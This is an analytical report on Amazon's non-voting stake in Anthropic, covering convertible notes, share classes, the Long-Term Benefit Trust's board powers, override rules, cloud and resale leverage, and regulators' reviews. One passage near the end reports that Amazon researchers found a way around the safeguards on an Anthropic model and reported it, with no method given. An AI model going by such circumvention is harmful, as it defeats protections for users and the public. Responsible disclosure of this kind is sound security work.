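# Amazon's investment in Anthropic without a board seat: control, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the dispute over independence

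## What did Amazon buy, and what did Anthropic say about its governance?

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models and presents itself as focused on safety. On 25 September 2023 it announced that Amazon, the retail and cloud-computing company, would invest up to $4 billion in it. Amazon took a minority stake without a board seat, and Anthropic said that its governance had not changed. When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, Amazon held about a seventh of the company and still had no vote. Regulators in Britain and the United States have looked into whether investments this large give investors influence in other ways.

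Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one of the filings for its listing, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors.

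### The money, in order

Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic the year before Amazon's deal for an estimated 10%, according to Confino (2023), in *The buzzy AI startup just got up to $4 billion in funding*, and a funding round in May 2023 had valued Anthropic at nearly $5 billion. Amazon and Anthropic gave no new valuation with their deal, so outsiders could not work out what share of the company $4 billion would buy.

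Amazon invested its first $4 billion in two parts: $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. These figures come from *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator that later examined the deal. Each part was a convertible note, which is a loan that its holder can turn into shares on agreed terms, so the "minority stake" of 2023 was, strictly speaking, a loan with an option on shares. The notes could convert only into non-voting stock, which carries a claim on the company's value but no vote.

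In November 2024 Amazon committed another $4 billion, again through convertible notes, which brought the total to $8 billion. Some of the notes had converted to stock by early 2026. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had marked up its holding because of this conversion and a new funding round at Anthropic. The markup accounted for $12.3 billion of the $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains that Amazon booked on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026.

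The next deal came in April 2026, when Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more over time. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) puts the valuation at $350 billion before the new money. Other investors had paid on a valuation of $380 billion in February, and Anthropic had since received offers at more than $800 billion, so Amazon bought in at a low price. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* describes the investment as half of an agreement in which Anthropic also promised Amazon more than $100 billion in cloud spending.

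Amazon had paid $18 billion by the autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which takes the total from Amazon's quarterly report. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing the July 2026 report, puts the unused part of the April commitment at $15 billion. The two figures agree. The first two deals account for $8 billion and the April payment for $5 billion, so the other $5 billion must have come out of the promised $20 billion, leaving $15 billion. This later money seems to have gone directly into stock, since the remaining notes all date from the 2023 and 2024 deals.

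### From a loan to a share without a vote

While Amazon holds a note, it is a creditor, and the note gives it no shareholder vote. The number of shares Amazon can claim is the note's principal divided by its conversion price. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic had redacted several conversion prices in the contracts it filed in October 2026. The prices on Amazon's notes were public three weeks later. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives them as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note. Buyers in the public offering paid $83 a share.

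When Amazon converts a note, Anthropic issues stock in place of the debt. Before the listing, Amazon received non-voting preferred stock, a type of share that usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares when a company pays out. At the listing, that preferred stock became Class N common stock, and the notes now convert into Class N as well. Anthropic's registration statement describes Class N as identical to Class A, the stock that the public buys, except in voting and conversion. Each Class A share has one vote, while Class N shares have none except where the law requires it. Amazon still gets the same dividends and the same rise in price as any other shareholder.

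Amazon cannot vote its Class N stock, but the stock generally converts to voting Class A stock when its owner sells or transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. A pension fund that bought a tenth of Amazon's holding would therefore get some 194 million votes, although the single Class F share held by the co-founders' company would still outweigh them.

Non-voting stock also changes what Anthropic has to publish. *Adding it Up*, a newsletter analysis of the filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus identifies principal holders and related persons by their voting securities. Amazon's holding therefore falls outside the sections where an investor would normally look for a company's most powerful shareholders.

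The notes gained value as Anthropic's share price rose because they converted into a fixed number of shares. Using the final prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that Amazon could exchange $6.2 billion of principal for 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. At $83 each, those shares were worth $152.8 billion. The average and the two conversion prices imply that about $2.2 billion of the principal was convertible at the lower price and $4 billion at the higher. If so, all the money from the November 2024 deal was still in notes just before the listing, and a little under half of the first $4 billion had already become stock.

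Anthropic carries the same notes as a debt at their current value, so it records a loss when its own success makes them more valuable. That loss was $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, by Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the filings. On 30 September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

### Amazon's holding at the listing, and the 12% limit

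Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took the headline figures from the final prospectus. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic, all of it Class N, worth about $161 billion at the offering price. Converting every remaining note would raise its holding to 23.6%. Google held 13.4%, also all Class N, including shares it bought for $10 billion at the listing. The table breaks down Amazon's figure using share counts that Cape Fear Advisors took from the prospectus, with the first row calculated by subtraction.

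| Amazon's position | Shares (millions) | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred stock that became Class N at the listing | 1,644 | |
| Notes converted at the listing | 293 | |
| Held after the listing | 1,936 | 14.6% |
| Notes not yet converted | 1,548 | |
| Holding if every note converted | 3,484 | 23.6% |

Published figures for Amazon's stake differ slightly. Technopolis News reported 14.7% and 23.8% two days before trading began, when Anthropic had not yet enlarged the offering. The final prospectus came out before the banks that ran the sale exercised their option to buy 147 million more shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that they had bought all of them. Counting those shares, Amazon's stake falls to about 14.5%, or 23.4% with every note converted.

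Amazon left some of its notes unconverted because their terms allow conversion only while its stake in Anthropic stays at or below 12%. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the offering. Since Amazon could evidently have waived it, the limit does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon. A waiver would not have given Amazon any votes, because the extra shares would have been Class N like the rest.

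Amazon can own 14.6% of Anthropic despite a 12% limit because the limit governs the conversion of notes and does not oblige Amazon to give up stock it already has. Rijo summed up the term as Amazon capping its stake at 12%, which makes it sound like a limit on the whole holding.

That is only part of the answer, because Amazon's former preferred stock alone made up about 12.4% of the shares outstanding after the listing. If the contract measured the 12% limit against that total, Amazon could not have converted any notes, yet it converted notes into 293 million shares. The contract must use another measure, most likely a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those under employees' options. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that there would be 18.1 billion shares if Anthropic issued everything it might have to, compared with 13.2 billion outstanding.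 Excluding Amazon's own unconverted notes, the wider count is 16.6 billion. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 11.7% of that, which is consistent with it having converted nearly as much as the limit allowed. This is a reconstruction from share counts, and the contract's own definition may differ in detail.

The remaining notes became what the prospectus calls rollover notes. At the end of each quarter, Amazon can convert as many of them as the limit then permits, and Anthropic must repay in cash whatever remains when the notes fall due. Amazon can convert more when Anthropic issues new shares to others or when Amazon sells some of its own. It could therefore turn all the notes into shares over the years without ever holding 23.6% at one time. The conversion price is the lowest of the original price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price, so Amazon would receive more shares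 if the stock ever fell below a few dollars.

### What the companies said about the board

Amazon and Anthropic announced the 2023 deal in a joint statement on Amazon's website. They said Amazon would have a "minority ownership position" and described the cloud and chip arrangements at length, but did not mention the board, an observer or the Trust.

Anthropic said more in its own post, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*. It repeated that Amazon would take a minority stake and added, "Our corporate governance structure remains unchanged". The Trust, it said, would continue to guide Anthropic in accordance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how Anthropic tests and safeguards increasingly capable models. This claim about structure fits what Amazon had bought, since a lender with an option on non-voting shares plays no part in electing directors. Anthropic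 did not say in the post that Amazon had no board seat, and it made no promise about the future.

Both companies addressed the board seat in August 2024, when the CMA opened a merger inquiry into their partnership. Amazon's spokesperson said in an emailed statement, carried by The Mainstream, that the company had "no board seat nor decision-making power at Anthropic". *UK's CMA Launches Merger Inquiry Into Amazon Partnership With Anthropic*, published by PYMNTS, reports that Anthropic also told reporters Amazon had no seat. Amazon was disappointed that the CMA had not ended its inquiry, while Anthropic promised to cooperate. Both had an interest in playing down Amazon's influence, since the CMA was considering whether the partnership amounted to a merger. Their statements about the seat are still credible because the CMA could easily have checked who was on the board, but Amazon's claim about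 "decision-making power" is vaguer and deserves less trust.

The further claim that Amazon has no board observer is less well supported. A board observer may attend board meetings and see board papers but may not vote, so an investor with an observer would learn nearly everything that a director learns. The claim was made as early as May 2024 by a third party, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. ITIF's *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Amazon-Anthropic Partnership* (2024), which argues that the deal was not a merger, lists the absence of "a director or observer role" among the publicly reported details of the partnership. ITIF had no part in the deal and was repeating what others had reported, not quoting a contract. Its statement is reasonable evidence that Amazon had no observer in the spring of 2024, but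 it does not show that Amazon had agreed never to have one.

The CMA's September 2024 decision is better evidence of the contract's terms, because Amazon had disclosed its rights to the regulator. Amazon was entitled to consult with Anthropic's management, advise it on significant business issues, and raise concerns about those issues with Anthropic. Neither the consultation right nor the right to raise concerns is a right to attend board meetings as an observer. But the CMA deleted parts of its entries on both rights for commercial confidentiality, and it removed a third entry altogether, so the published decision does not rule out an observer right.

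## Who elects Anthropic's board, and can investors override the Trust?

In mid-2023, a few months before Amazon invested, Anthropic adopted the rules by which the Trust elects most of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted those rules as outside counsel, described them that October in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock lets it elect directors but has almost no financial value. At first the Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Shareholders elect the rest.

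Five voting trustees run the Trust. Anthropic picked the first five, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so the trustees regularly decide whether to keep one another. They must weigh the same things as the directors, including shareholders' profits. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold confidential customer information or refuse requests that would take far more effort than they are worth.

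Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain actions that could materially affect the company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), puts the notice period for certain major transactions at five days. The trustees cannot veto such a transaction, so to stop it they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected within those five days. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), overstates the Trust's formal powers when it describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. The Trust's vetoes mainly protect its own board seats. For example, Anthropic needs the Trust's consent to enlarge the board unless the Trust can fill at least half of the new seats.

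Electing directors does not give the Trust control over them, either. Amazon is now a shareholder, and Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that the directors the Trust elects still owe legal duties to shareholders.

The trustees must normally agree to any material change to the Trust, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can make one without them. Morley and colleagues called this override "a kind of failsafe" and explained that the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

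A separate provision lets Anthropic, and groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, enforce the trust agreement. Someone needs that right because a trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. The right is much weaker than the override, since it only lets its holders make the trustees keep to the agreement. But the drafters based eligibility on equity and did not mention votes, so Amazon may own enough to join such a group unless the agreement limits the right to voting stock.

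### The Trust's directors and trustees

Amazon's money probably helped the Trust gain its second and third board seats early. According to Fried and Reiter, the second seat was due in May 2026 or when Anthropic had raised $5 billion, and the third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. Anthropic had passed these fundraising milestones by May 2024, having raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. TIME reported that the two seats would therefore come in July and November 2024. The investments that made people doubt the Trust's independence brought forward its right to elect a majority of the board by two and a half years.

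The trustees were slow to use that right. They elected their first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, and later elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In April 2026 they added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. By then, the Trust had been entitled to elect a majority for about 17 months.

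By then the board had seven seats, four of which belonged to the Trust, but published accounts differ on who held the fourth. Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. The pseudonymous writer loops, who studied the September 2026 charter, concluded by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that it was Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. If Fried and Reiter are right, the Trust's majority depended on a co-founder's vote and so was not very independent of the founders.

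The Trust's majority lasted just over five weeks. Kreps left the board in May 2026, and in October the trustees had still not filled the seat. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, as loops points out, so he would have decided any vote that split along those lines.

Four of the seven board seats, or 57%, did not bring full control. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, some matters could require either the approval of 61% of the directors or the consent of the director whom preferred shareholders elected, apparently Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Anthropic listed these matters in an unpublished agreement with investors. It dropped the rule from its charter in September 2026, but loops suspects that the agreement still gives Razavi some powers.

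Only one of the first five trustees remains: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust. He serves with Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined them in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), which still left one seat empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had held that seat for seven months before leaving in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees are not allowed to hold a financial stake in Anthropic, but the prospect of a senior job there could also affect how they behave.

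The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who left for a US government post in 2024. None of the four current trustees comes from AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, judged that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### Could shareholders overrule the Trust?

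In a 2024 post on his blog AI Lab Watch, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might have no real power, since shareholders could override the trustees. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the vote required. Shareholders might never need to hold that vote, because trustees who expected to lose their powers would avoid doing anything shareholders disliked. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic kept the details private because they would look bad.

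This was a good argument against assuming that the Trust had real power, but it could not prove that the Trust was weak, because that depended on voting thresholds Anthropic had not disclosed.

The same month, TIME raised the concern that Amazon and Google could force a change to the Trust. Israel answered that this would be impossible because neither company owned voting shares, so their stock would not count towards the supermajority. Anthropic's Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, would not count either.

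Stein-Perlman then obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware, and it supported Israel's answer. He reported in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that shareholders could approve a change to the charter's provisions on the Trust with 75% of the voting power, rising to 85% from November 2025. The count excluded the Trust's Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock, the kind Amazon's notes converted into. Shareholders could also approve a change by a second route, which from the same date required 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock.

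Three-quarters of the board also had to agree under either route, so a majority elected by the Trust could have blocked the change. Stein-Perlman also noticed a clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic from disempowering the Trust at all while Class T stock existed. But these rules came from the charter, and the trust agreement, which was still secret, might have contained an easier route.

When non-voting stock is left out of the count, its owners can neither help pass an override nor block one. Suppose a company has 100 equal shares, 28 of them non-voting, about the proportion that Amazon and Google held after the listing. If all 100 shares counted and could vote, an override at 85% would need 85 shares. The owners of the 28 could not force an override by themselves, but they could block one, because everyone else would have only 72. If only voting shares count, the override needs 85% of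 those 72, or 61.2 shares.

Leaving out Amazon's and Google's shares also makes each voting share more powerful. Stopping an override takes 16 opposing shares when all 100 count, but only 11 when 72 count. By Fried and Reiter's figures, each of Anthropic's seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, so together they held about 13 of every 100 shares. That is enough to block an override only if Amazon's and Google's stock is not counted. The second route needed most of the founders' stock in any case. If the 85% rule still applied, the founders could probably have protected the Trust from all the other shareholders before the listing, provided they stayed united.

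### Fried and Reiter's criticism

Fried and Reiter call the override a "kill switch" and think investors are better off with it. They base this on two companies whose investors had no such power. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the brand's licence in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, and then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there, against the directors' wishes.

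OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, apparently in part over safety. They had to take him back after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left the company. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases, people whom investors could not remove harmed the investors as well as their own mission.

Trustees who can lose their powers have a reason to back down before shareholders override them. But they will also find it harder to defend the mission when doing so costs shareholders money, which is the authors' main criticism of the override. The authors expect that shareholders would not use it if humanity were actually at risk, partly for fear of public criticism, but would use it if the Trust's directors were behaving unreasonably. That is not very reassuring, because in a real dispute the two sides would probably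 disagree about how large the risk was. Fried also acknowledged to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the arrangement is untested.

The criticism that Wall Street holds a veto does not apply to Amazon, because the supposed veto belonged to shareholders with votes and Anthropic's two biggest corporate backers had none. Fried and Reiter recognise that founders willing to give up some profit could make the override difficult or even impossible to use. They expect a stock-market listing to weaken that protection by diluting the founders' shares.

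### What the 2026 listing changed

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the listing would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the resulting five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
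|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote in all |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | The co-founders' company (the Founder LLC) | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
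| T | The Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |

Classes E, F and T have no economic value. The single Class F share gives the founders the deciding vote on the directors the Trust does not elect, so on a board of seven the Trust fills four seats and the founders effectively fill three. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock cannot dilute the Class F share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, whereas Class T has no expiry date.

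When the founders' Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published by KSL. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, because a new owner could replace only some of the directors each year. For now, the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its nominating committee doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

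The override has also changed, and the 85% figure is no longer reliable. loops found no shareholder override in the September 2026 charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October. Mowshowitz concluded more firmly from the registration statement, which Anthropic filed later that month, that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. His conclusion does not specify the percentage they need.

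The share counts fit Mowshowitz's reading. According to Lichtenberg, each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Together they have nearly a fifth of the Class A stock, which adds about nine percentage points to the founders' 50.1%. That gives them just under 60%, enough to win any ordinary vote, but they would need allies to reach a supermajority like the old 85%. Class E gives employees votes on a few matters without giving them any more of the company's value, and voting on an override is a likely reason for creating it. If the Class F share counts in an override vote, nobody else can override the Trust against the founders' wishes.

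Amazon still has no say in ending the Trust. Its non-voting stock gets a vote where the law requires one, but Delaware law generally requires that only for changes to the class's own rights, and ending the Trust would not be such a change. The trustees could still face pressure from people with money at stake. Founders and employees own a great deal of ordinary Anthropic stock, and at OpenAI the directors backed down largely under pressure from staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so most of their personal gains would go elsewhere, but employees as a group have made no such pledge.

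Anthropic's 2023 statement that its governance "remains unchanged" was accurate about the rules, because Amazon's deal did not alter who elected directors, what the Trust could do or how shareholders could override it. The board elected under those rules has changed a great deal since then, partly because money from Amazon and Google triggered the Trust's extra seats ahead of schedule. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for the listing and gave the new voting power to its founders and employees.

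## What influence can Amazon have without a vote?

Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing capacity, has promised it more money and resells its models. It could pressure Anthropic by withholding any of these, or by hinting that it might. How much pressure it could apply depends on how well Anthropic could do without Amazon and how much Amazon would lose in a dispute.

### Chips and data centres

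Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage" (prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg). If Anthropic moved all its work to another supplier in 2028, it would still owe Amazon the rest of the minimum, so a threat to leave would not be very convincing. Anthropic does have one protection, which is that it pays only as Amazon hands over the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

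The Next Web reports that the April 2026 deal also commits Anthropic to several generations of Amazon's Trainium chips, up to Trainium4. Anthropic already uses more than a million Trainium chips, according to the online broker Webull. Software tuned for Trainium needs reworking before it runs well on other chips. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, lists technical barriers among the obstacles to changing cloud provider. Amazon benefits too, because Anthropic helps it develop future Trainium chips.

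Amazon can probably put the most pressure on Anthropic by choosing which customers get new capacity first. Anthropic was short of capacity when it signed the April deal. Demand for Claude had grown so fast that thousands of users had suffered outages, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon had invested $50 billion in one such competitor, OpenAI, two months before the April deal. If the contract allows any flexibility on delivery dates, Amazon could hurt Anthropic without breaching the contract by serving OpenAI first.

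Anthropic has spread its orders widely, however. It has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, so the minimum it owes Amazon is about 40% of its commitments to the three companies. Its commitments to all suppliers total roughly $900 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and Amazon's share of that is about 12%. When it announced its May funding round, Anthropic (2026) listed up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom, and more from SpaceX. It still described Amazon's cloud business as its "primary cloud provider and training partner". The other suppliers would help Anthropic survive a long dispute with Amazon, but they would help less in a sudden one because large data centres take years to build and suppliers may have little spare capacity at short notice.

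### Money that arrives with the chips

Press reports said that up to $20 billion of the investment Amazon promised in April depended on "commercial milestones". The contracts that Anthropic filed in October suggest that these milestones concern computing capacity. Rijo's account of the contracts distinguishes the revenue targets behind Google's funding from the "capacity units" behind Amazon's. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report that its funding facility opens as Amazon itself meets targets for delivering computing capacity. Neither account mentions a revenue condition on Amazon's money. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, including the number of capacity units, so there may be other conditions. On this evidence, Anthropic can get the remaining $15 billion without reaching any level of sales, but only as Amazon delivers the computing capacity.

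If Amazon delivers late, Anthropic waits for both the capacity and the money. This would also delay Amazon's own income, since Anthropic does not pay for capacity it has not received. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, in May 2029, so Anthropic could lose some of the funding if the delay is long enough.

Google's conditions more directly affect how Anthropic runs its business. According to Rijo, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Postponing a product or turning away a customer would make such a target harder to reach but would not delay Amazon's money. Google still had $20 billion to pay before the listing, subject to conditions, and its $10 billion share purchase halved that amount.

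The listing has made both promises less important. According to Zinner, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private sale of shares alongside it, nearly eight times the $15 billion Amazon has left to pay. Anthropic must meet about $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year after 30 September 2026, so for now it could manage without Amazon's money. That may change in a few years, since most of the $900 billion in commitments falls due later.

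Much of Amazon's money also comes back to Amazon. FTC staff called this "circular spending" after studying agreements that required AI developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon, more than three times the $33 billion Amazon will have invested if it pays everything it has promised.

### Sales through Amazon's cloud

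Many businesses buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes reported a share of 48% for the first half of 2026, so the share must have dropped below 44% in the third quarter.

In 2025, Amazon and Google together brought in about $2.16 billion, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue. This figure comes from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of what Reuters found in a confidential draft of the prospectus. The published figures do not show Amazon's share separately.

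Anthropic counts the full price of a marketplace sale as revenue and the marketplace's fee as a cost. OpenAI has said this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The method also makes Anthropic look slightly more dependent on the marketplaces, whose share of its 2025 revenue falls from 47% to about 43% when the fees are taken out.

Reuters estimated those fees at $351 million for 2025, or about 16 cents per dollar of marketplace sales. They seem to have gone up a lot since. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that payments to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Rijo reported that Anthropic's revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, and 48% of that is $7.8 billion, so the fees would be at least 34 cents on the dollar. Either the marketplaces now take a much larger share of each sale or the $2.7 billion includes payments for something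 else.

As a reseller, Amazon could promote Claude less and its own Nova models more, or ask for a higher fee. It also handles customers' payments. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, so a dispute could delay payments to Anthropic even when the customer had a contract with Anthropic itself. Amazon can also see what Anthropic charges on its platform, which is useful for pricing its own competing models.

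Customers can also get Claude from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, though. Anthropic's agreement to offer its models on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, is not exclusive. If Amazon made Claude harder to buy, some of the more than 100,000 customers who use it through Bedrock might switch to another cloud. Amazon would then lose its fee on Claude, and might lose those customers' other computing work too.

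Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Before the filing became public, analysts at PitchBook (2026) said that if Amazon or Google pulled back, it would hurt both Anthropic's sales and its fundraising. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Amazon has misused its position. Zinner likewise cautions that the suppliers' contract rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

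### Advice, takeover bids and a phone call

Amazon has the right to consult with Anthropic's management and raise concerns, which gives it a regular way to make its views known. Managers do not have to follow Amazon's advice, but they know it comes from their main cloud provider.

According to the summary of the CMA's 2024 decision, Amazon was also entitled to "first notification" of any potential change of control over Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer within a certain time. The CMA removed these words from the full text it published the following month. They very probably describe the third right missing from that text, which makes it less likely that the CMA was concealing a right to a board observer.

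A company thinking of buying Anthropic might have held back if it knew that Amazon would hear of the offer and could outbid it. But the right does not let Amazon block a sale, and it has mattered less since the listing, because a buyer would now have to deal with the founders' majority of the general vote and the Trust's majority of the board.

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is the main reason to doubt that it would use its commercial power harshly. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and stock at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026. That is more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years, which averages $11 billion a year, or about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. If a dispute reduced the value of those holdings by 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion on paper, more than Anthropic must spend with it in an average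 year.

Amazon's stake makes it unlikely to cut off Anthropic's chips to win an argument. But the stake also gives Amazon a reason to press for whatever it thinks will make Anthropic more valuable, such as faster growth or an earlier product release.

Amazon can also do Anthropic serious harm without intending to. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newly released model, Fable 5, and reported it to Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). By the next evening, the US government had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to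 withdraw its most powerful models.

Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of other companies' models were also a concern, and nothing in Nolan's account suggests that he asked for controls on Anthropic. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. Any security researcher could have reported the flaw, but few could have raised it with the Treasury secretary that day. Amazon's access to officials did not come from its shares or contracts, and its large stake did not prevent the damage.

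### What regulators examined

The main question in the CMA's inquiry was whether the partnership was a "relevant merger situation", because the CMA could refer it for an in-depth investigation only if it was one. That required the companies to have "ceased to be distinct" and the deal to be large enough in Britain. Companies can cease to be distinct without either buying a majority of the other, if one gains "material influence" over the other's commercial policy. This is the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises.

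On 27 September 2024 the CMA closed the case because the deal was too small. Anthropic's turnover in Britain did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA did not find that the two companies together supplied 25% or more of any product or service. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had consistently told the CMA that it did not.

According to the CMA, an agreement to supply computing capacity or distribute models may create such influence if the developer becomes so dependent on the cloud company that the company can affect the developer's commercial policy. Rights to consult and advise can also contribute. In November 2024 the CMA also found that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024).

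Anthropic would probably no longer be too small for the CMA to review. Its worldwide revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and the £70 million threshold is less than 1% of that. The CMA normally has only four months after a deal, or after learning the material facts about it, to refer it for in-depth investigation, so it probably can no longer reopen the 2023 deal, but it could review a new one.

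In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships for a market study, and its staff published their report a year later. They found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and that at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The consultation right matches what the CMA found in Amazon's deal, but the staff anonymised much of the report, so it is hard to tell which findings apply to Amazon.

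They also found that the cloud companies could obtain sensitive information, including details of AI development methods and customer usage figures, and might use it to build competing products. Internal documents showed that some of the companies had considered the possibility of a cloud company buying its AI partner outright.

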